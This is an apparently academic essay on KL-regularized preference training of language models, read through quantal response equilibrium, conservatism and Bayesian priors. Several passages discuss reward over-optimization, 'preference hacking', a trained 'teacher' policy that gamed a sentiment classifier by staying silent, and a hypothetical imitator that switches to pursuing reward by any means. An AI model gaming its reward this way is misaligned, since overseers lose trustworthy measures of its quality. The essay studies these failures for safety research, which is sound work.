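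They also designed a game in which noise alone cannot explain the players' choices. Each player has a safe choice paying 160 or 200 cents and a risky one paying 10 or 370. The safe choice is up for the row player and left for the column player. Let p be the probability of right and q the probability of up. The row player's expected gain from choosing up instead of down is 320p − 170, and the column player's expected gain from choosing right instead of left is 170 − 320q. Suppose p were below one half. The row player's gain from up would be negative, so a noisy but payoff-sensitive player would choose up less than half the time. The column player's gain from right would then be positive, so p would be above one half, a contradiction. Therefore, in every quantal response equilibrium without risk aversion, column players choose right at least half the time.

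In the experiment they chose it 35% of the time, and left was the majority choice in all six sessions. The estimate of r that best fits this game is 0.44, compared with 0.42 for Ochs's games and 0.43 for the four games in the table. The people who played the safe-or-risky game also chose between lotteries, with no opponent, and those choices gave an estimate of 0.31.

That agreement is impressive, but the noise estimates differ widely between games. The fitted error parameter, which is the inverse of precision, was 0.010 in Ochs's games, 0.042 in the four games and 0.150 in the safe-or-risky game. Goeree and colleagues suspect that differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures explain the variation, and note that counting in pennies instead of dollars would multiply the error parameter by 100. We can therefore infer little about a person from an estimated precision without knowing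 the game and the units.

### Different people, different precision

People also differ in precision, and the average of their logit choice rules is not itself a logit rule. Suppose half the players have a precision of 0 and the other half a precision of 4. When one option is worth 1 unit more than the other, the group chooses the better option 74% of the time on average, which a single precision of about 1.05 would also produce. But if the gap grows to 2 units, the group chooses the better option 75% of the time, while the single-precision model predicts 89%. An experimenter who assumed identical players would wrongly conclude that their precision fell as the stakes rose.

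*Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) builds this variation into the theory. In one version, players differ in precision and everyone knows the true distribution. In another, players underestimate how precise others are, because they cannot imagine anyone much more skilled than themselves. If players in the second version also respond perfectly to their mistaken beliefs, the result is the cognitive hierarchy model, in which each person thinks a limited number of steps ahead. In the paper's experiments, players varied in precision and, in some games, underestimated the precision of others. However, the competing models fitted about equally well in most of the games.

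A quantal response equilibrium assumes that players hold correct beliefs as well as respond noisily. The evidence for correct beliefs is much weaker than the evidence for noisy responses, which matters for the comparison with preference games.

### Comparisons with other theories

Predicting better than Nash equilibrium is weak evidence for a model when Nash equilibrium predicts people's choices poorly. *Stationary concepts for experimental 2x2-games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) compared Nash equilibrium with four alternatives on 12 games, six of them constant-sum, using 108 independent groups that each played 200 rounds. The alternatives were quantal response equilibrium, two sampling theories, and impulse balance. In the sampling theories, people judge their options from a few observations. In impulse balance, they tend to move toward whatever would have paid more last time, and they count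 losses double.

The first results contained calculation errors. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, corrected them and found that Nash equilibrium clearly fits worst and the other four concepts fit about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepted the corrections but disputed that the four fit equally well. In their tests, both sampling theories beat quantal response over all 108 groups, and no comparison with the three rivals favored quantal response. They also objected that the fitted precision ranged from 0, which is random choice, to 3.62 across the data sets their critics had used, and asked what anyone could learn about behavior from such a number.

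In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison. They collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 automatically generated two-by-two games. Each participant played 20 different games, against a new person each time and without feedback. They then trained a neural network to predict the choices from the payoffs. A model's completeness is how far it gets from random guessing (0%) to the network's accuracy (100%).

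| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% |
| Quantal response to a rival who plays at random | 77.5% |
| Quantal response equilibrium with risk aversion | 78% |
| The same, with separate beliefs about the rival's noise | 86% |
| The same, with both kinds of noise varying by game | 95% |

Noise accounts for most of the improvement over Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium part contributes nothing visible here, since a player who expects the rival to choose at random fits slightly better than one with correct beliefs. That is less damaging than it looks, because these people were playing each game once and had no chance to learn what others do. (Every game also had at least one equilibrium without randomizing, so matching pennies was excluded.)

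The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with a fixed precision. People respond more erratically in some games than in others, and Zhu and colleagues could predict which games from the payoffs. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer over the games that scored as more complex and were less sure of their choices. So people's precision seems to depend on how hard the problem is, and a developer who sets one τ for every prompt does not reproduce this.

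### Language models as players

Researchers now fit the same equations to language models. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models an asymmetric matching pennies game in which the row player again chooses the top row half the time in Nash equilibrium. At the largest prize, the models that reasoned before answering chose the top row in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People chose it 96% of the time in an earlier experiment with the same payoff ratios.

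Foster's results for individual prompts show that language models are not quantal responders with roughly human precision, although these averages suggest they are. Foster varied the actions' letter names and their order in the prompt, and ran each version many times. For 65 of the 72 versions of the row player's problem with unequal prizes, Gemma 4 chose the same action in all 40 replies. When the prizes gave no reason to prefer either action, it chose the first one listed in all 1,440 replies. The average in that case was 50% only because Foster listed each action first half the time, so a logit curve fitted to the pooled data would have treated a fixed response to order as random error.

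Raising the prizes tenfold changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points, which resembles the absence of a payoff-magnitude effect in people, although the models' prizes were imaginary. The models also failed when Foster removed the game and told them to choose one letter with a given probability. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always chose the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal. All six models came close to the requested frequencies once they could draw random numbers, but in the game itself several often drew none even when they could.

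Randomness in a model's pooled behavior is therefore poor evidence about noise in its response to payoffs. A language model can still carry out a KL-anchored equilibrium, because training toward π* adjusts the probabilities of its responses directly, without the model having to decide to randomize.

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 choices from six deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series in Selten and Chmura's games. They compared the logit equilibrium with a generalization that lets the players' choices be correlated and allows a separate amount of disobedience for each action. The generalization fitted better on all twelve human games and on the combined data from models playing each other. The logit equilibrium fitted better when they paired human and model choices as independent draws. In a two-by-two game, however, the generalization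 has four parameters, while the four outcome frequencies it is fitted to contain only three free numbers. The logit equilibrium has at most two parameters, so comparing the fits is not very informative.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also estimates a precision for language models and warns against treating it as a measure of their rationality. Multiplying every payoff by a constant divides the estimate by that constant, so the paper reports both the raw estimate and one adjusted for the range of payoffs. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) fits quantal response with fixed beliefs separately from quantal response equilibrium, which is sensible because the two assumptions have differed considerably in how well they describe people's behavior.

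For payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) puts the human estimates in the behavioral literature at 4 to 16. Win probabilities also run from 0 to 1, so this range corresponds to a τ between about 0.06 and 0.25. The τ = 0.1 in the earlier examples would then make a policy about as precise as a person in a laboratory experiment. The estimates vary too much between games for this range to be a sound basis for choosing τ.

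### Noisy users and cautious policies

The noise can also come from the person using a model. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults several AI models, each built by a developer with its own interests. A doctor, for example, might consult models that each favor a different company's drugs. The central assumption is that some weighted combination of the developers' objectives comes close to the user's.

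If the user always takes the action that looks best, the guarantee that she does well requires that a perfectly aligned model could teach her exactly which action is best. If she uses quantal response, it is enough that such a model could teach her roughly how good each action is. She then gets close to the outcome a perfectly aligned model would have given her, in every equilibrium among the developers. Smoothness helps because a small error in her estimates can completely change a best response but shifts a quantal response only a little. Collina and colleagues allow two interpretations of her behavior. She may be boundedly rational, or she may have committed herself to choosing this way because of the guarantee, in which case the softmax formula describes a deliberate policy rather than mistakes.

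Risk aversion, the other factor from the laboratory work, also has a counterpart in preference games. Horwitz and colleagues replace each response's average win rate with a measure that also depends on how much its win rate varies across rival responses. They build on a risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium from Eric Mazumdar and colleagues. Suppose response A beats every rival response with probability 0.5, while B beats half of them with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Both have an average win rate of 0.5. One standard risk measure takes the average of exp(−2 × win probability), then the logarithm, and divides by −2. It leaves A at 0.5 and lowers B to about 0.35. If μ gives the two responses equal probability and τ = 0.1, the policy then chooses A about four times as often as B.

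With risk adjustment, the two players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant. Horwitz and colleagues prove that a single policy can still train against itself, as in the ordinary preference game. In their experiments, the risk-adjusted policies won more often on safety comparisons, with no statistically significant loss in overall preference.

Goeree and colleagues estimated risk aversion, r, because people undervalued large prizes, whereas Horwitz and colleagues choose a risk measure to avoid a policy that does well on average but fails badly for some users. This is a good reason to change the objective, but it isn't evidence that the KL penalty represents error.

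### Is a trained policy making mistakes?

A person whose mistakes lead them to play a quantal response equilibrium would want to switch to the best action if they knew the true expected payoffs. A policy at the KL-anchored equilibrium can't improve by switching, because the penalty is part of what it is trained to maximize. In the three-response cycle at τ = 0.1, switching to always answering C would raise the policy's win rate but lower its payoff after the penalty.

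As Zhao and colleagues note, the ordinary logit response also exactly maximizes expected payoff plus an entropy bonus, so the formula alone cannot distinguish a player who errs from one who wants variety. The hidden-payoff account in economics, which Rogers and colleagues call the purer interpretation, also involves no mistakes. Players respond perfectly to payoffs that include a disturbance the researcher cannot observe. But that disturbance is random and differs from one decision to the next, whereas the term that μ adds to a response's payoff is fixed, and the developer can compute it. That term can also break monotonicity, and the noise theory then loses its best feature, the prediction that errors that lose more payoff are rarer.

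Modeling noise with the penalty also risks counting it twice, because P already includes the mistakes judges make when they compare responses. Suppose every judge prefers A to B but mislabels one comparison in five, so that P(A ≻ B) = 0.8. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy always answers A, as it would with perfect labels. Suppose we then add a penalty with τ = 0.1 and a μ that gives the two responses equal probability. With perfect labels, A's win rate is 0.5 higher than B's and the policy answers B 0.7% of the time. With the noisy labels, the gap is 0.3 and the policy answers B 4.7% of the time, so the judges' errors make the policy worse even though most labels still favor A.

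A developer who knew the error rate could recover the true probability, (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 1. In practice, a preference model trained on the labels cannot distinguish judges who made a mistake from judges who sincerely prefer B, and reducing τ treats both the same way. Judge noise and policy noise therefore need to be handled separately.

The supposed errors also have an odd center. In ordinary quantal response equilibrium, the least precise players choose uniformly at random, but a heavily penalized policy returns to μ. Treating the penalty as noise would therefore mean assuming that a confused player falls back on a pretrained language model. Real choosers do have defaults. Foster's models chose the first-listed action whenever the payoffs didn't favor any action, and people favor prominent labels and positions. These defaults count against a uniform center, but they don't particularly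 support μ. An imitation policy fitted to human choices is a better candidate, and it belongs with the reading of μ as prior knowledge.

### What can be said for the noise reading

One reply is that language models do behave randomly, because they sample their responses. This reply works for the economists' version of the equilibrium, where μ is uniform, but fails for the version developers use, because lowering the sampling temperature has a different effect from lowering τ. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each response's probability and rescales the results, if a response is treated as a single choice instead of a series of tokens. In the three-response cycle with τ = 0.1, this changes the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C from 0.506, 0.192 and 0.302 to about 0.67, 0.10 and 0.24, so the policy favors A more. Reducing τ to 0.01 instead nearly removes A's advantage. If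 μ were uniform, lowering the temperature and lowering τ would have the same effect against a fixed rival.

Another reply is that a policy should prepare for rivals who err. Suppose judges are evenly split between A and B, A beats C with probability 0.9, and B beats C with probability only 0.6. Without a penalty, any mixture of A and B is an equilibrium, because nobody plays C and so B's smaller advantage over it doesn't matter. With a uniform μ and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy plays C about 3.7% of the time and favors A over B by roughly 51% to 46%. So the penalty rewards robustness to a rival's bad responses. But the effect is small, and it disappears as τ approaches zero, because C's probability shrinks much faster than τ and the policy approaches an even split between A and B.

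Incomplete training makes a much better argument. Start from μ, fix the rival, and remove the penalty entirely. At each step, multiply every response's probability by exp(η × its win rate), where η is the step size, and rescale. After n steps the policy is

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(nη P(y ≻ π'))

This is exactly the best reply under a KL penalty with τ = 1/(nη). For example, twenty steps of size 0.5 give the same policy as unlimited training with τ = 0.1. In this case, τ measures how unfinished the optimization is, and the errors center on μ because training began there.

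The match is exact only while the rival stays fixed. If the policy trains against itself, the exponent adds up its win rates against every earlier version, whereas the equilibrium formula uses only the win rates against the final one. Without a penalty, each additional training step against a fixed rival reduces the influence of μ, as one would expect if that influence were an error that practice removes. With the penalty, more training brings the policy closer to π*, but the influence of μ remains as long as the developer keeps τ fixed.

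## Second view: the penalty as conservatism

If μ still shapes the policy however long training lasts, a developer needs a reason to want that influence. Munos and colleagues give two reasons, accuracy near μ and safety, and one can apply without the other. A perfect preference model would remove the concern about accuracy, but the concern about safety would remain if people sometimes preferred dangerous responses.

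Preference models make errors. Munos and colleagues trained theirs on 92,820 comparisons of summaries, and it agreed with people on at most about 78% of a test set restricted to high-confidence labels. When training exploits a model's errors, the measured score keeps rising while real quality falls, a failure called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in 2023 by training against an imperfect copy of a known reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their result as a parabola, with the real reward rising and then falling as the policy moved away from its starting point.

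Munos and colleagues suspected something similar in a policy they had trained only to beat μ. When a larger model judged the outputs, this policy beat μ 94% of the time, less often than any of their other trained policies did, and it lost to all of those. They suggest "preference hacking" as the cause. But the policy also had the lowest win rate against μ under the preference model used in training. A policy that had exploited that model's errors should have scored well there, so incomplete training explains the result at least as well.

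### A limit on harm

The equilibrium formula multiplies μ(y) by a factor of at most exp(1/τ) and divides by Z, the average of these factors under μ. Each factor is at least 1, so Z is too, and no response can become more than exp(1/τ) times as common as under μ. If h(y) is the harm a response does, and is never negative, multiplying by h(y) and summing gives

Σ π*(y) h(y) ≤ exp(1/τ) Σ μ(y) h(y)

It is enough that μ's responses cause little harm on average. The developer doesn't need to know which responses are harmful or how to measure harm.

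At τ = 1 the factor is 2.7, which is a useful promise. If μ gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 responses, π* gives it less than three times in 10,000. At τ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000 and the same calculation allows a probability above 1, so it promises nothing. Munos and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 0.005, 0.008, 0.01 and 0.02 and used 0.008 in their main comparisons, where the factor is about 2 × 10⁵⁴. (They used 0.05 for a policy trained on rewards, but rewards have no fixed scale, so the two numbers aren't comparable.)

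Testing μ more thoroughly doesn't help much. If 10,000 sampled responses contain no harmful one, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.03%. To guarantee with the same confidence a rate under 1% after training at τ = 0.1, the developer would need about 6.6 million samples with no harmful response. At τ = 0.008, the developer would need more than 10^56.

But the bound is a worst case, so the policy can be safer than the bound guarantees. Suppose one response in a million from μ is harmful, and all the others tie with each other. The preference model wrongly predicts that the harmful response beats each of them with probability 0.6 or, if the error is larger, 0.9. Its win rate then exceeds theirs by 0.1 or 0.4 whatever the rival plays, so its odds grow by a factor of exp(0.1/τ) or exp(0.4/τ).

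| Penalty strength | Bound on growth | Harmful response, rated at 0.6 | Harmful response, rated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.1 in a million | 1.5 in a million |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.7 in a million | 55 in a million |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 7.4 in a million | 0.3% |
| 0.02 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 148 in a million | 99.8% |
| 0.008 | 1.9 × 10⁵⁴ | 21% | over 99.9% |

So a penalty of 0.1 protects against this error, although this doesn't follow from the bound. The protection ends abruptly when the harmful response's advantage reaches τ log(1/μ(y)), which is 13.8τ here. At that point the harmful response is as likely as all the others together. A developer who halves τ to get a better policy may pass this threshold without warning.

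### Capping the growth directly

A developer who mainly fears unknown harms could set the cap by hand. Jessica Taylor studied such a method, quantilization, in 2016, and Cohen and colleagues describe it as closely related to KL regularization. A quantilizer ranks responses by score, keeps the top ones that together have probability q under μ, and samples from those in proportion to μ. Each response it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, so expected harm grows by at most a factor of 1/q.

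Sampling from the top fraction q of responses gives the same guarantee as the KL penalty when q = exp(−1/τ). That fraction is 37% at τ = 1 and 1 in 22,000 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.008 it is so small that no feasible number of samples would be expected to contain even one response from it.

The quantilizer is the better design for addressing this fear. Suppose the developer knows only that the average harm under μ is at most c. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the response whose probability the new policy has raised by the largest factor, and expected harm is c times that factor. Among policies that keep this factor at or below 1/q, the quantilizer has the highest average score. The KL penalty is instead proportional to the average logarithm of the factor, so it can allow a very large increase in the probability of one rare response if its score is high enough.

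The quantilizer isn't always safer in practice. With q = 1%, the probability of the harmful response in the table rises to 1 in 10,000 in both cases, which is worse than under the KL penalty at τ = 0.1. But that probability stays at 1 in 10,000 no matter how much the preference model overrates the response. In a preference game, the ranking also depends on the rival, so a quantilizer would need its own equilibrium.

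### An adversary who alters the payoffs

Another argument for conservatism treats the penalty as insurance against mistakes in the payoffs. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that a KL-penalized policy is optimal against an imagined adversary who changes the rewards within a limit. For a fixed rival, the adversary subtracts Δ(y) from the win rate of each response, subject to

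Σ μ(y) exp(Δ(y)/τ) ≤ 1

Lowering some payoffs requires raising others. By Jensen's inequality, the most damaging permitted choice against a policy π is Δ(y) = τ log(π(y)/μ(y)). This choice meets the limit exactly, because the sum becomes Σ π(y) = 1, and it lowers the policy's expected payoff by τKL(π‖μ). Maximizing the win rate minus the penalty is therefore the same as maximizing the worst-case win rate.

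In the three-response cycle at τ = 0.1, the adversary's changes are exactly the adjustments that equalized the three win rates at the equilibrium. Brekelmans and colleagues connect this to the indifference in ordinary mixed equilibria.

The limit also determines how large an error the policy is protected against. The adversary can lower a single response's payoff by at most τ log(1/μ(y)), because that response's term in the sum cannot exceed 1. For a one-in-a-million response, this maximum is 1.38 at τ = 0.1, which is larger than any possible win rate. At τ = 0.008, the threshold where the harmful response took over in the table, it is only 0.11.

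Brekelmans and colleagues consider a single agent. In a preference game both players pay a penalty, so applying their result to each of them produces two adversaries, one working against each player. At the equilibrium both adversaries choose the same Δ, and the win probability of y over y' becomes

P(y ≻ y') − Δ(y) + Δ(y')

The KL-anchored equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of this altered game, which has no penalty. In the example, A beats B with probability 0.772, B beats C with probability 0.956, and C beats A with probability 0.672. Every response wins exactly half the time against π*.

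This makes the insurance less attractive than it is for a single agent. The adversary's alteration changes a response's strength by the same amount against every rival, as an error in a score would. But a preference model can also misjudge one particular pairing, which this alteration can't represent, and developers use preference models because pairings matter. The rival's own adversary also keeps the rival close to μ, so the policy is prepared for a cautious opponent. An unpenalized rival that always answers C can therefore beat it.

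### Matching the penalty to the data

The adversary's limit depends on μ and τ, not on how many comparisons people have labeled. If the labeled responses came from μ, rare responses also have the least data, so it makes sense to allow larger errors for them. But log(1/μ(y)) grows too slowly to match the growth in error. Among 100,000 labeled responses, one with probability 0.1 appears about 10,000 times, and a simple count estimates its win rate with a standard error of about 0.005. One with probability 0.00001 appears about once, for a standard error of about 0.5. The error is 100 times as large, while log(1/μ(y)) is only five times as large. Real preference models generalize between similar responses, so these counts exaggerate the problem, but the KL penalty still doesn't account for where the model generalizes well.

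Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π‖μ) = ½ Σ μ(y) [π(y)/μ(y) − 1]²

The reason for squaring is a one-line inequality. If e(y) is the error in a response's estimated payoff, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ π(y) |e(y)| ≤ √(1 + 2χ²(π‖μ)) × √(Σ μ(y) e(y)²)

The last factor is the typical error on responses from μ, and more data will reduce it. The factor before it shows how much larger the error can be for the new policy. A limit on the KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee.

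Huang and colleagues add this penalty to the KL penalty instead of replacing it. For payoffs between 0 and 1, no response can then become more than 1 + 1/τ times as common as it was under the reference policy, up to a constant factor. At τ = 0.008 that limit is about 126, compared with 2 × 10⁵⁴ under the KL penalty alone.

They illustrate the difference with four responses and ordinary rewards. The reference policy gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time, and a response worth 0 almost all the rest of the time. The other two responses are rare, each with a probability of, say, 1 in 2,000. One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the data contain neither, so training may confuse them. If it does, then at τ = 0.05 the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare response about 96% of the time. The policy with both penalties gives it 0.5% of the time and gives the decent response nearly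 all the rest of the time.

A stronger KL penalty would work in this small example. At τ = 0.15, the policy gives the decent response 94% of the time. But Huang and colleagues also construct a more complicated case in which no penalty strength works well.

They tested both penalties by training a one-billion-parameter language model to summarize posts. The KL version was direct preference optimization (DPO), which optimizes the usual KL-penalized objective without fitting a separate reward model. With a penalty strength of 0.05 and one pass through the data, the chi-squared version beat a baseline 56.5% of the time and DPO 55.8%. After four passes, the win rates were 48.0% and 38.0%, and with a strength of 0.005 they were 51.6% and 0.5%. The choice of penalty made little difference at the usual setting but mattered much more with longer training and a weaker penalty.

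The guarantee is weaker for preference games. With rewards, the method does nearly as well as any policy whose responses are common enough in the data. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have the same guarantee for an equilibrium. They describe two games that differ only in their preferences. Each has an equilibrium policy that makes no response more than twice as common as it is under μ. In at least one of these games, any learning method returns a policy that some rival beats about 53% of the time on average, however much data the method receives. An equilibrium has to withstand every rival, so data about the equilibrium policy's own responses are not enough. Their method for preference games needs data that also cover a nearly best reply to whatever policy it learns.

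### Learning without added pessimism

When developers can't collect new labels, the cautious approach in the literature is explicit pessimism. The learner considers every preference model that fits the data reasonably well and chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable one. Ye and colleagues applied this approach to the KL-penalized preference game in 2024. Huang and colleagues point out that it is computationally inefficient because the algorithm has to construct the set of plausible models and optimize against it.

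*Beyond Pessimism* (2026) shows that this step can be unnecessary. Its method estimates the payoffs by least squares and computes the KL-penalized equilibrium as if the estimates were correct. The paper proves that the error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. For earlier pessimistic methods, the rate was 1/√n. With 100 times as much data, the guaranteed error falls by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

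The penalty makes this possible by keeping the equilibrium stable. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally common under μ, and τ is 0.1. An error of 0.04 in the estimated difference between their win rates lowers the policy's penalized payoff against a fixed rival by 0.0020, while an error of 0.02 lowers it by 0.0005. Halving the error quarters the loss, so if estimation errors shrink like 1/√n, as they usually do, the loss shrinks like 1/n. Without a penalty, a tiny error can switch the policy completely from one response to another.

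This is the best recent evidence that the penalty provides some caution, but the result depends on strong conditions. The error is measured with the penalties included, so a small error means that the policy is near π*, not that π* is safe. The bound also contains the factor 2η + 10η³, where η corresponds to 1/τ. That factor is 12 at τ = 1, about 10,000 at τ = 0.1, and about 20 million at τ = 0.008. Proofs of this kind often overstate the constants, but taken literally, the bound would require tens of millions of comparisons to guarantee anything at the penalty strength Munos and colleagues used.

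The proof also assumes unilateral concentrability, which means that the data cover the equilibrium policy paired with any alternative a player might switch to. This assumption removes much of the danger that conservatism is supposed to address, because it leaves few relevant alternatives that the data cover poorly.

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) extends the approach to games with several players whose interests may partly coincide. It obtains the 1/n rate for Nash equilibria and a 1/√n rate for coarse correlated equilibria, which are joint patterns of play that no player would abandon in advance for a fixed action. It also gives a practical algorithm for coarse correlated equilibria, whereas earlier work assumed that the necessary solvers existed.

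### Rare responses with extreme payoffs

Staying near μ is less reassuring when a few rare responses have enormous rewards. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if rewards under μ are heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from μ. Rewards are heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

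Suppose the probability of a reward above t under μ is 1/t³. A policy that raises the probability of rewards above 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 gains about 1.5 in average reward, with a divergence of about 0.013. Raising the probability of rewards above a million to 1 in a million gives the same gain with a divergence of only about 0.00003. If the extreme rewards are errors, the policy gets a high score for responses that are no better than those from μ. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

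A preference game avoids this failure as stated, because win rates never exceed 1 and, as Kwa and colleagues note, bounded rewards prevent it. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy with a divergence of 0.013 from μ can change its win probability against a fixed rival by at most 8 percentage points. This is an advantage of preference payoffs over unbounded scores.

But limiting the payoff doesn't limit the harm. A comparison records which response is better, not by how much, so a disastrous response and a slightly clumsy one can lose equally often. Kwa and colleagues give the related example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses. If a language model's worst responses are rare and extremely harmful, only the exp(1/τ) factor limits their expected harm, and at small τ that factor is too large to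 be a useful limit.

Light tails aren't sufficient either, because the errors must also be independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that when both conditions hold and quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty makes true quality grow without limit. Their counterexample without independence has errors that average zero at every level of quality but vary only among middling responses. The highest-scoring responses are then mostly middling ones with large positive errors, and as the score threshold rises, their average quality returns to that of an ordinary response.

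Kwa and colleagues also tested real reward models, scoring 30,000 random token sequences with each of two models and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with one of them. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. When they searched for inputs with unusually high rewards, using the best one 1% of the time would have raised average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. Since Gao, Schulman and Hilton still found over-optimization, they suspect that errors depend on quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked.

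### When the reference policy is an imitation

The safety argument assumes that μ is a trustworthy policy. Usually, μ is a model trained to predict what trusted people would write. Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to such a model doesn't guarantee staying close to what those people would write.

Suppose a person would never do X, and a model of that person does X with probability 0.005. The model is a good imitation, since the divergence of the person from the model is only about 0.005. A new policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes does X. Training the imitation makes the person's behavior likely under the model without making everything else impossible.

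Better imitation may not help. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable explanation of the person's past behavior and favors the simple ones. Every explanation has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, such as a new kind of request, and then predicts that the person will pursue reward by any means. Both fit the past data equally well, so the imitator can favor the original only because the variant needs a longer program. If the variant is 100 bits longer, the imitator still gives it at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the original's weight. A policy that switches to the variant then has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 69 nats, however long it continues.

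Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues ran a small experiment. The language model Mixtral played a student, and a trained policy played the teacher, earning reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. They limited the policy's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 over a 256-token conversation. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, and staying silent added little divergence. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's teaching better than this policy's in 89% of comparisons, and better than that of the policy limited to 10 in 85%.

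A policy that always does something with a probability of 1 in 22,000 under μ has a divergence of 10 from μ. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the policy was probably further from real teachers than from the model of them. In longer conversations with the same total divergence limit, the average divergence per token was lower, but silence was about as frequent or more frequent. A small average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that behavior has changed little.

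The preference game also limits how far the equilibrium policy can move from μ. A player can always choose μ and incur no penalty, so the equilibrium payoff, 1/2 − τKL(π*‖μ), can't be negative, and KL(π*‖μ) is at most 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 that is 5, which is less than either limit in the experiment. At τ = 0.008 it is 62.5, several times the KL needed for the silent teacher. The penalties used in practice are therefore too weak to rule out a policy that always fails in that way, though a strong penalty would.

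Cohen and colleagues don't recommend dropping the KL divergence. They show that a limit on total variation distance, which adds up absolute differences in probability, would be worse because the policy would raise the probability of only the reward-maximizing actions, even with a perfectly trustworthy reference. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the policy from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference.

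Cohen and colleagues recommend changing μ instead. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the person assigns to it. If one of these models is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is within the same divergence of the person. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the system defers to a human with the remaining probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at scale, and Cohen and colleagues accept that a policy kept close to it might never be as capable as an unrestricted one.

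## Third view: the penalty as prior knowledge

On the prior-knowledge reading, developers keep a policy near μ because μ contains information about how people write and act that win rates reflect too weakly or not at all. This differs from conservatism, where the reason for staying near μ is that it is familiar.

The information can be too weak to rule out gibberish. Suppose one good answer always beats each of a million meaningless strings, which tie with each other. The good answer's win rate is then 0.5 higher than any string's, whatever the rival plays. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, this advantage multiplies its odds against each string by exp(5), or 148, so the equilibrium policy gives the good answer only once in about 6,700 replies. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows far more strings, about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and a single good answer would need a τ below 0.0005 to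 appear even half the time. If μ instead gives gibberish a total probability of 1%, the policy at τ = 0.1 produces it about once in 15,000 replies.

The payoff may contain no information about which convention to follow. Two drivers do equally well whether both keep left or both keep right. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest case. Agents that learn to communicate by playing only with each other would almost certainly not learn English, so they would do badly with an English speaker.

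### The reference policy as a Bayesian prior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the solution to KL-penalized training on rewards has this form, μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ)/Z, where μ is the prior and the exponential of the reward acts as the likelihood. As in the derivation of the best reply, maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from this posterior, which statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for whole sequences of states.

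For a preference game with a fixed rival, exp(P/τ) replaces exp(r/τ) as the likelihood, and it can be rescaled into a probability of keeping a sample. Draw a response from μ and keep it with probability exp((P(y ≻ π') − 1)/τ), which is never more than 1. The kept responses follow the best-reply formula exactly. In the three-response cycle, with a rival that plays μ and τ = 0.1, just under 1% of draws are kept, and among these A, B and C have the probabilities 0.777, 0.048 and 0.175 found earlier. Filtering and training are therefore two ways to reach the same target. Korbak and colleagues consider the main advantage of the Bayesian view to be that a developer can choose the target first and then decide how to approximate it.

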